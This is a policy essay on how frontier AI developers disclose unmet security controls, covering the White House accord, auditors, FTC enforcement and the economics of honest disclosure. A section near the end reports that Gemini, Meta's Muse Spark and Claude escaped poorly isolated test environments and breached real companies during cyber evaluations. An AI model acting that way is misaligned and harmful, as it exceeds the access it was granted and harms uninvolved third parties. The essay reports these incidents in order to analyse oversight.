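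Developers may not learn much more about the tests. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes them as a process that companies may assess their own models against. But under the order itself, the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate".

The government has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

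The government has good reasons to classify the tests. Foreign intelligence services could learn from published tests which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that every trusted partner must use multi-factor login. The partners' names are more sensitive, since an attacker could use them to find where to look for early access to a model, but the government could publish the criteria without the names.

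The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also argues that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation deserves to be a trusted partner without published criteria. It proposes two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.
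- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

The research centres already have secure facilities, so they could work with classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists also points out that the centres' agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. That would help them resist pressure from a developer. But because they depend on government money, they would find it harder to tell the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, that the NSA's threshold was wrong.

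The second proposal is cheaper and would help partners more. If NIST published the criteria, a developer could check whether a trusted partner must meet every control or may join with a plan of action. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether a hospital with old password-only accounts would be refused early access, admitted for 180 days, or admitted without being asked about them.

### The four points of the Joint Commitment

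On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes parts of the text, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises its four points. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed dates for carrying them out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

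| Point | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Responsible team | To give an internal team the authority to put the controls in place | Form the team by 31 December |
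| External auditor | To have an outsider evaluate the controls and the team | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the team and review the auditor's reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

These deadlines are for setting up the checks, not for fixing the problems they find, and they are tight. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to work before a board committee meeting on 31 January. The minimum standards are due that same day, so the committee could be reviewing the company's compliance before there is a finished standard to audit against.

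The controls mostly concern what a model might do to others, such as breaking into another organisation's computers, rather than who might steal the model. These risks partly overlap. An AI agent that finds a password for one of the 40 accounts on cluster B can log in as easily as a human thief, so an auditor might reasonably examine those accounts. The same auditor might never ask about a shielded building or about vetting staff to guard against foreign intelligence services. A partner worried about stolen weights should therefore find out what the audit covered before relying on it.

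The auditor's task is also unclear. In the Cato Institute's summary, the auditor evaluates whether the company has adopted the controls and set up the team. But according to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the company hires the auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean monitoring the models themselves. An auditor could check the controls and the team by reading policies and interviewing staff, but would need continuing access to the company's systems to monitor the models.

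### Who sees the auditor's findings

The auditor's reports go to the board committee. Neither the Cato Institute's summary nor CNA's account of the December meeting mentions a duty to send them to the government, partners or the public. They also don't mention a duty to list unmet controls or to meet them by a certain date. A company could do all of this voluntarily, and its board could demand a deadline.

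Imagine that the developer with 40 password-only accounts had signed the commitment. By the time its auditor arrived, it had moved six of the accounts, and the board committee might read:

> Control 12 fails for 34 accounts on training cluster B. An AI agent that obtained a password could use any of them, because the software does not require a second proof of identity.

Its website might carry a different statement:

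> An independent auditor has completed its review of our internal controls.

Both statements would be true, but many readers would assume from the second that the developer had passed. The form merchants use for card security makes it harder to give that impression, because it requires an answer for every requirement and a label on any partial assessment. A partner that reads the website should ask which controls the auditor examined, how many failed and when the developer expects to fix them.

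Companies also choose their own auditors, who do not need a government licence. The Cato Institute counts this as an advantage because it avoids the delays and rigidity of licensing. Some auditors disagree. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

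Both pieces come from people whose firms sell audits, and rules for auditors would keep out some of their cheaper competitors. Still, they have a point, because an auditor that accepts a week of interviews will be cheaper than one that wants two months with the engineers, and less likely to find the 34 accounts. A company that only needs to report that it hired an auditor has little reason to pay for the longer audit. CMMC deals with part of this problem by approving the firms that can assess contractors.

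Much therefore depends on the board committee. The accounting firm EY's guide *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encourages directors to oversee AI more actively. A director who reads the finding about cluster B can ask for a deadline for closing it and refuse an open-ended waiver. But the directors are responsible to the company, and publishing an embarrassing finding is rarely in its short-term interest.

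### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that he left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. But the FTC enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute reports the argument that the companies exposed themselves to this law by making their promises public.

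To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It has used this approach for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could plausibly apply the same approach to the accord, but the strength of its case would depend on what the company had claimed.

The FTC would have a strong case if the developer announced that its auditor had found every control in place when the auditor had reported 34 failing accounts, because the claim was false when the developer made it. The case would be weaker if the developer promised to hire an auditor by 31 December and never did. The FTC could argue that the developer never intended to keep its promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after breaking it. A failure to maintain "robust" controls would be harder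 still to prove, because nobody has answered the Cato Institute's question about who would decide what "robust" means.

The website statement about a completed review falls somewhere in between. It is literally true, but it could still mislead by omission, since a customer might reasonably care that the review found an open route into a training cluster. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation, but it would first need a reason to suspect the omission. If the audit report goes only to the board, an employee may have to alert the agency.

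The penalty may not deter companies either. A first deception case often ends in an order requiring the company to change its behaviour, with fines if the company breaks it. For a partner, the order might be more useful than a fine because it could require outside assessments for many years, and the company could no longer leave the arrangement at will.

Other enforcers could act on the same statements. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The allegations remain unproven. Anthropic went public that month, so US securities law now prohibits it from misleading investors about anything important to them. If it falsely claimed to have passed an audit, shareholders who lost money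 might sue even if the FTC did nothing.

The Cato Institute also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. If it did, companies would have a reason to ask for narrow audits they were sure to pass, and if a bad audit made prosecution more likely, they would also have a reason to keep the auditor's wording vague. A better rule would give credit to a company that found a gap, reported it and fixed it on time.

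### The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

SAFA, a standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could supply the common criteria that the accord lacks, but as of early December 2026 none of the three had confirmed its launch. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. The name, timetable and planned tasks come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so they could still change.

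The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. According to 李's summary, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

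Several decisions still matter a great deal for partners:

- **Membership.** The rules for joining are still open, but the founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of openly downloadable models, although a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer in later.
- **Testing.** Some members of the working group want SAFA to add tests to those run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may lack the resources to do enough. They have not agreed on how to divide the work.
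- **Audits.** SAFA's plan to approve auditors could answer the complaint about the accord's loophole, but the developers being audited would control the body that gives the approval.

These details come from 李's summary, which also lists possible leaders. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some people on the list had not yet been approached. An adviser from outside the member companies would make SAFA's judgements more credible, especially if the adviser could publish disagreements.

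None of the reported plans would have developers inspect one another's security. The closest proposal came from Elon Musk, who suggested in September that rival labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Those tests would cover a model's behavior rather than its protection against theft.

Extending the idea to security would give inspections access to scarce expertise. Few people know how to protect model weights from a state, and many of them work for frontier developers. An engineer from a rival would probably notice quickly that cluster B lets people log in with only a password. But the developer would be showing a competitor how its training systems work. The inspector might also exaggerate a problem to delay a rival's product, or overlook one because the rival will be inspecting the inspector's own company next month. An inspection team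 drawn from several companies and led by an outsider would reduce these risks but not remove them.

Competition law could also be an obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". He is concerned that the leading companies would use shared rules to keep out challengers.

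### Beside RAND's industry-led model

RAND's 2025 study of governance models gives some idea of what SAFA would need. In the industry-led model that Mitch and colleagues sketched, developers earn a certificate and must fix failures under corrective action plans or risk losing it. A public registry lists certificate holders. Even with these features, the model got only medium-low ratings for security and compliance.

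| | Joint Commitment | SAFA, as planned | RAND's industry-led model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the standard? | Not settled | SAFA | The industry |
| What happens to unmet controls? | No known duty to list or close them | Not settled | The developer has to follow a corrective action plan |
| What can a partner look up? | Who signed | Nothing yet | Who is certified |
| What happens if a developer fails? | Possible action over false public claims | Not settled | It can lose its certificate |

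The Joint Commitment lacks most of the features that Mitch and colleagues gave their industry-led model, so on their reasoning it should probably rate no higher. It could do better because its signatories risk more than their reputation, which is the main thing RAND's certified developers would risk. They signed beside a president who can punish them in other ways. The Cato Institute worries about this because the Joint Commitment sets no limits on how the government may punish a company. Fear of unpredictable punishment might make companies keep their promises, but it would also make them more reluctant to admit a gap in compliance.

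SAFA's founders could choose to match the industry-led model. A registry should show each member's certificates, how many items it has open, and when the last one is due to close, because certificates alone would leave partners unsure what remains open. The founders would have to agree to this before any of them knew how its own entry compared with the others.

### The case for self-regulation, and against it

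Supporters' best argument is that AI models are changing faster than Congress can legislate, while companies can revise a voluntary standard as soon as they learn that it has missed something. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI was already obsolete, according to Duball. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. If the alternative in late 2026 was no federal rule, an auditor who reports to a board was an improvement.

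The Cato Institute adds a strong argument for audits, which is that they can find flaws before anyone gets hurt and leave a record for the courts. If a rogue agent later got into another company's systems through the 34 accounts, a judge could see from the audit record whether the developer had known about them. But Cato goes too far in concluding that the accord assures the public that developers meet the highest standards, because the public may never see what the auditors found.

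Critics think the companies' incentives are the main problem. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. A developer that spends six months replacing its old cluster loses ground to one that leaves its security unchanged, while much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. An audit whose results stay inside the company does little to change these incentives. The accord also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it, including any new company that reaches the frontier next year.

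Amodei has moved closer to the critics. On 30 November he called for legislation that would require developers to assess risks and host outside evaluators, and would let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice an account left open that a short audit would miss. Such a law would help partners most if evaluators could report unmet controls outside the company without needing its permission.

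The critics seem right about what the accord can achieve as it stands, but the supporters are right that it is easy to change. The companies could agree by 31 January that each auditor will publish a one-page statement listing what it examined, how many controls failed and when the company expects to fix them. This would not require an act of Congress, and the statement need not reveal where the failures are. If a company objected to publishing even the number of failures, its partners would learn something from that too.

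## What a partner can infer from a disclosed gap

Contractors, cloud providers, shops and AI developers can all fall short of a security requirement, but they have to admit very different things to very different readers:

| Arrangement | What must be disclosed | To whom | Forbidden gaps | When gaps must close | After a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Score, scope and plan status; every result if an outsider assesses | Defense Department | For conditional status, most serious gaps and a few basic ones | Within 180 days | False Claims Act liability |
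| FedRAMP | Every risk the assessor finds, then regular updates | Agencies and FedRAMP | High risks, under the older rules | 30 to 180 days under the older rules; targets under the new ones | It counts against the provider's certification |
| PCI DSS | An answer for each requirement | The merchant's bank or the card brand | Any unmet requirement, if the merchant claims full compliance | By a date the merchant gives; 180 days after a breach | Fines on the bank, or loss of card payments |
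| SL5 draft | Nothing | Nobody | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Anthropic's framework | Security measures, with redactions | The public | None that the company cannot redefine | By target dates the company can move | Depends on laws such as SB 53 |
| EU code | All security measures, with reasons for any replacements | AI Office | A listed measure with no adequate replacement | No fixed date | A fine, if the claim answers a formal request |
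| SB 53 | The developer's framework, with reasons for material changes | The public | None | No fixed date | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Joint Commitment | No known duty to list gaps | A board committee sees the audit | None known | No known date | Possible FTC action |

Only CMMC, FedRAMP and PCI DSS set any deadlines in days. In all three, a recipient of the disclosure can also take business away from a firm that misses a deadline. The arrangements written for AI developers have neither feature.

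The arrangements also differ in how much detail they give organisations that a breach would hurt. An agency can read a cloud provider's open risks, but a firm that subcontracts to a CMMC contractor may see only a compliance status, and an AI developer's cloud host may see only what the developer chooses to publish. In most of these cases, a partner has to decide how far to believe a short claim.

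### How much a claim is worth

Suppose 100 developers report on the login control. Fifty meet it and say so. Of the other 50, a share *f* falsely claims to meet it, and the rest admit the gap. A partner sees 50 true claims and 50*f* false ones, so the chance that a claim is true is 50/(50 + 50*f*), or 1/(1 + *f*).

| | *f* = 0.6 | *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 50 |
| False claims | 30 | 5 |
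| Admitted gaps | 20 | 45 |
| Chance that a claim is true | 63% | 91% |

Both columns have the same number of developers with secure logins. The second looks worse to someone who counts admitted gaps, but the claims in it are much more reliable.

The result also depends on how many developers meet the control. If 90 of the 100 did, a claim to meet it would be true 94% of the time even with *f* at 0.6. If only ten did, which is more realistic for a shielded building, a claim would be true 16% of the time, and lowering *f* to 0.1 would raise that only to 53%. A partner therefore needs better evidence for claims about the highest security levels than for claims about ordinary logins.

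Admitting one gap can make a developer's other claims more believable. Suppose 100 developers always report honestly and another 100 claim every control whether or not they meet it. In each group, half meet the login control and half vet their staff, with no connection between the two. The 25 honest developers that meet both controls claim both, as do all 100 developers in the other group. All 25 honest ones vet their staff, but only 50 of the others do, so the vetting claim is true for 75 of the 125, or 60%. Only an honest developer would admit the login gap, so if it also claims to vet its staff, that claim is true.

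Real developers don't fall into such clear groups, and a dishonest one could admit something trivial to seem candid. An admission is better evidence of honesty if it hurts the developer.

### What makes developers admit gaps

A developer that misses a control can compare the cost of admitting it with the expected cost of lying. For example, admitting the gap might lose it $10 million in business, while a false claim might have a 5% chance of discovery and cost $100 million if discovered. Lying would then cost $5 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money will lie. If the standard accepts declared gaps without a penalty and customers stay, admitting the gap might cost only $2 million in paperwork and extra questions. Admitting it is then cheaper than lying, so *f* should fall.

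A higher chance of discovery would have a similar effect but is harder to arrange. MORSECORP settled over its false score after an insider sued.

Partners can easily undo the benefit of penalty-free disclosure by dropping every developer that admits a gap. Disclosure is then penalized again, *f* rises, and the partners are left with the developers that meet the control and those that lie about it. A partner would do better to announce in advance which gaps it will not accept and what temporary protection it expects for the others.

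A partner should be most suspicious of claims about the gaps it refuses to accept, since developers have the strongest reason to hide those. Under CMMC, for example, missing multi-factor login rules out conditional status, so a contractor has more reason to misreport it than a gap in one of the minor controls it may leave open. A partner with time to check only a few claims should start with those about unacceptable gaps.

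Leniency toward disclosed gaps may also lead some developers to stop fixing them. Suppose that, out of 100 developers, the number that meet the login control falls from 50 to 40, while *f*, the share of noncompliant developers that claim to comply, falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A claim of compliance is then true 87% of the time instead of 63%, which helps partners, but ten more developers have weak logins. Enforcing a deadline for closing disclosed gaps is the obvious way to encourage honest disclosure without delaying fixes.

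### When silence is bad news

Many developers don't say whether they have a particular control. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that this pushes sellers to disclose.

In a simple hypothetical example, five developers have 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 unmet controls, and each can prove its number. If all five stay silent, partners assume that each has the average, 10. The developers with 0 and 5 look worse than they are, so they publish. The remaining three average 15, so the one with 10 now gains by publishing too. That leaves an average of 17.5, so the developer with 15 publishes. Partners can then work out that the last developer has 20, even if it stays silent.

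This works only if developers can prove their numbers. With self-attestation, the developer with 20 unmet controls can simply publish a 5.

Partners can infer less from a developer's silence when disclosure would harm the developer, and disclosing security gaps could help attackers. Suppose five developers have 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 unmet controls, and publishing harms each of them as much as appearing to have six more. The developer with none still publishes, because partners would otherwise assume it had 10, the average for all five. The other four average 12.5, so the developer with 5 publishes as well. The remaining three average 15. Publishing would make the developer with 10 appear to have only five fewer, which doesn't make up for the harm, so it stays silent along with the other two. A partner can tell that a silent developer has at least 10 unmet controls, but not whether it has 10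 or 20.

Partners must also believe that the developer knows its own gaps. A developer that has never searched for stray copies of its weights has nothing to report about them, and partners can't tell it apart from one that searched, found several, and didn't disclose them. This gives a careless developer a reason not to search.

Finally, partners have to notice a company's silence and act on it. In Wang and colleagues' study, 11 companies scored zero on weight security. If partners had treated all 11 as insecure, we would expect those with good security to have published something to set themselves apart. Some of the 11 had few weights to protect, but the result still suggests that a company loses little by staying silent. A standard can make silence easier to notice by requiring an answer for every control, as the merchants' form does.

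### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Two studies of older voluntary schemes found that members were, if anything, worse than outsiders. A developer's decision to join a security standard may therefore not be a good sign, even though careless developers are free to stay out.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular websites, comparing those that displayed a seal to reassure visitors about privacy with those that didn't. He judged whether a site deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

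| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, while BBBOnLine examined them in more detail. BBBOnLine's better result is based on only three untrustworthy sites, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and the programme had a backlog. It reported 631 certificates in total and later closed to new applicants.

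Edelman shows that a label should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy organisations are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, because 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones.

In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and still fit the study's result, since a site can correct its privacy policy and still send junk mail. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A partner could make the same mistake with a developer that meets every control in the SL5 draft but still has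 password-only accounts.

Edelman also applied recent ratings to TRUSTe's earlier membership lists. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later ones could exploit. Because the ratings were all recent, the figures cannot show whether individual sites got worse.

The chemical industry's scheme was closer to a security standard. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but did not have to cut pollution by any specified amount. Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, which no outsider had to verify. The association told members to "move at the pace that's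 right for them", so they were in effect following plans of action with no closing dates.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tracks 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It uses official reports of toxic emissions, weights them by how dangerous each chemical is, and compares each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and sector. Of these firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996.

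Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and also dirtier than expected for their size and sector. The association required all its members to take part, so many of the firms in the programme in 1990 had joined the association for other reasons. But firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 also tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out.

Members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore found no good evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm. Careful reporting could also have made members look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in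 those years, so outsiders could easily have credited the programme with a general trend.

King and Lenox suspect that such schemes need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can see how each firm performs and do not compete with it. Neither study covered a scheme that made members disclose each unmet requirement, so the results don't show whether disclosure would have helped. The studies still show that membership alone is poor evidence, because the firms with the most to gain from a label include some that most need to improve their image.

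Adverse selection may matter less for frontier AI, because there are few developers and most might join a prominent standard. The greater danger would then be that developers join and stop making an effort, as some of the chemical firms may have done.

### The test environment that several developers shared

Even an honest organisation can make a false claim by mistake. In 2026, several developers found that Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities, had run some of their tests on machines that were not supposed to have internet access but did.

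In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a test involving a fictional one, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark also entered another company's systems during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that the model made changes there. Irregular told CNN that the Meta case involved exactly the same problem as incidents Anthropic had just disclosed.

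These developers depended on the evaluator's security, much as a partner usually depends on a developer's. They first needed to know whether the machines were isolated. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access, although the machines were connected. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner. If Irregular had attested in good faith that the machines were isolated, it would have been wrong.

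In the earlier example, *f* counts honest mistakes as well as lies. Penalty-free disclosure can reduce the lies, but it does nothing about a gap that nobody has noticed, because finding one requires someone to try the connection.

A developer also needed to know whether the fault had affected its past tests. Irregular said on 5 August that it had "no current open issues", which could be true without helping a client that wanted to know about a test in May. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find its own three incidents. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified Irregular on 27 July. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator should be able to tell a client, months later, whether its tests used a faulty configuration. To do that, the evaluator has to record which configuration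 each test used.

Third, a developer needed prompt news of problems at other clients. Irregular notified the affected developers in late July, about two months after the Gemini incidents. If anyone had noticed the fault in May and warned the other clients, those clients could have stopped their tests or checked the connection themselves.

Google confirmed its incidents publicly only in September, after a newspaper reported them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had told the companies concerned but saw no need for public disclosure, because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. That may be a fair reason not to issue a press release, but it would not have justified keeping the news from another of Irregular's clients, whose model might not have stopped.

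On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Under these practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should share incidents and near misses with the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. An evaluator's other clients might still learn of an incident too late. A contract could require the evaluator to warn every client within two days of finding a fault in a shared environment, without naming the client whose test revealed it.

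### What to tell a partner

A partner needs enough detail to decide whether a gap affects it and what to do in the meantime. If the developer with 40 password-only accounts has moved six of them, its disclosure to a cloud host might contain these entries on 1 May:

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Control 12 is unmet for 34 of our 2,000 accounts, all on one training cluster. |
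| Affected assets | The accounts can open the weights of one unreleased model. They cannot open your systems or customer data. |
| Attacker | Someone with a stolen password, including an employee who has watched a colleague type it. |
| Interim protection | Since 3 March the accounts have accepted logins only from a guarded room, and every login alerts the security team. |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure, who will answer your questions. |
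| Date | At least 20 of the 40 accounts will have moved by 31 May, and all of them by 15 August. |
| Evidence | A list of accounts taken from the login system today, and an assessor's test of the room on 10 April. |

The host can see that its own systems are not exposed, so it might accept the August date. An outside evaluator about to test the unreleased model might ask the developer to move those accounts first. Both would have made a worse decision if they had been given only a score of 99 out of 100. Of the seven items, developers are most likely to leave out the evidence, and without it the other six are only a more detailed self-attestation.

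Details of the affected assets and the interim protection would help an attacker most, because together they show what the accounts can open and what currently protects it. The developer can leave out the cluster's name, the software and the location of the room, because the host does not need them to make its decision.

Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If ten partners each had a 2% chance of leaking the disclosure in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. The developer can reduce this risk by letting partners read the disclosure on the developer's system instead of sending them copies. It should be more careful with a gap that will stay open until 2029, because an attacker would have years to use what leaks. On balance, the case for telling an affected partner about a short-lived gap seems strong. For a long-lived gap at the highest security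 levels, the developer might let a trusted assessor read the details and tell partners only whether they are affected.

Disclosure can also raise problems under competition law, because a developer's partners may include its rivals. The login disclosure contains nothing of commercial interest. But if a developer explains that a control must wait for a delivery of chips in March 2029, a rival can infer when the developer's new data centre will open. The developer could give rivals a later, vaguer date, or have an outsider pass on only what rivals need for their own security.

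Joint punishment carries more legal risk than the disclosure itself. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an industry body can penalise members for breaking a collective agreement. If several large developers agreed not to deal with a smaller one until it closed a gap, the smaller one could argue that they were using security as an excuse to shut it out. Partners face less legal risk if each decides separately how to respond to a disclosed gap. Separate decisions also make the consequences of admitting a gap milder, which should help keep *f* low.

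### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Some developers already exchange security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. Its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
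- threats, such as likely attackers and the routes they might use to reach or manipulate models
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in these categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It says the exchange has helped members improve their security, but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential and within competition law. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

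The forum's published descriptions do not mention members' own unmet controls, waivers or plans of action. A member could perhaps report its 40 accounts without a second login factor as a weakness that compromises a model's security. But the forum describes the agreement as covering information "unique to frontier AI", and any company could have such accounts. Most of the forum's examples also concern attacks that several developers might face, rather than one member's own gaps. The agreement is voluntary and "enables" members to share, so a member that did not disclose its accounts would not obviously be breaking it.

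Members have much better reasons to share a new jailbreak than to admit an unmet control. A jailbreak may work on everyone's models, so a member that reports one can expect useful reports in return, with little harm to its reputation. A member that admits to weak logins mostly helps the partners that rely on it, and gives its competitors something to use against it.

Faults at a shared supplier, such as Irregular's connected test machines, would be easier to add to the agreement, because every client benefits from a warning and the developer that gives it does not have to admit a failure in its own controls.

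## How tiered self-attestation can be checked

On 15 August the developer with 40 password-only accounts declares its plan complete. It signs a statement that it now meets every control, including multi-factor login for all 2,000 of its accounts. The statement contains four claims, and evidence for one may reveal little about the others:

| Claim | For the login control | Evidence that would support it |
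|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The login system can demand a second proof of identity | The written rule and a demonstration |
| It covers the stated systems | All 2,000 accounts need one | A full list of accounts and their settings |
| It works against the stated attacker | A thief with a stolen password cannot get in | Attempts to get in by people with that attacker's skills |
| The list of gaps is complete | The developer has no other unmet controls | No single test |

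The last claim, that no gap is missing from the list, is the hardest to verify. An assessor can test a control that the developer names, but to show that the list is complete, the assessor would have to search everywhere a gap could be, including on machines that the developer has forgotten or hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the completeness problem. It notes that small acts, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, are hard to detect but can have large consequences. Honest developers also have difficulty finding every gap, as Anthropic did with the contractor platforms where its filters were off.

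Assessors can still reduce the uncertainty by comparing the developer's list of clusters with its chip purchases and electricity bills. A cluster missing from the list is probably missing from the security plan too. Assessors can also have two teams search for gaps separately. If one team finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second team found half of the first team's gaps. It probably found about half of all the gaps, which suggests a total of 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because some gaps are hard for any team to find.

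### What each kind of evidence can establish

Document review is the cheapest check. A written rule shows that somebody decided on a control, and dated approvals show whether they did so before the assessor arrived. Documents are also the best evidence of who signed a waiver, but they reveal little about day-to-day practice.

Staff interviews can reveal where a developer's practice differs from its attestation. For example, an engineer who runs a compute cluster may mention that everyone uses a shared password when the usual login fails. An assessor should ask several people separately, because one person may not know or may be afraid to say. Even then, interviews are mostly useful for deciding what to check next.

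Configuration data, the settings a system is using, is much better evidence of coverage. If 40 of the 2,000 accounts lacked a second factor and an assessor checked 25 at random, the assessor would have a 60% chance of missing all 40. A query of the login system can check every account, and FedRAMP 20x encourages automated tests of this kind. However, the query won't find a machine that keeps its own passwords outside the login system. The assessor should run the query or watch someone run it, because a developer could edit the results.

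In a penetration test, testers try to break in with the developer's permission. They can combine several small weaknesses that would each look harmless on a checklist. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. The attacker that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, which is 260 times as much. The testers can make up some of that difference if the developer gives them passwords and network plans at the start, so a partner should ask what they were given as well as whether they got in.

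Hardware-based attestation uses a chip to report what software a machine is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The assessor then compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. This lets the assessor confirm, without relying on the developer's word, that a particular machine is running the approved software, but not that the software is secure or that the developer has no other machines. The check also depends on the chip being genuine.

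### Checking a sample of the claims

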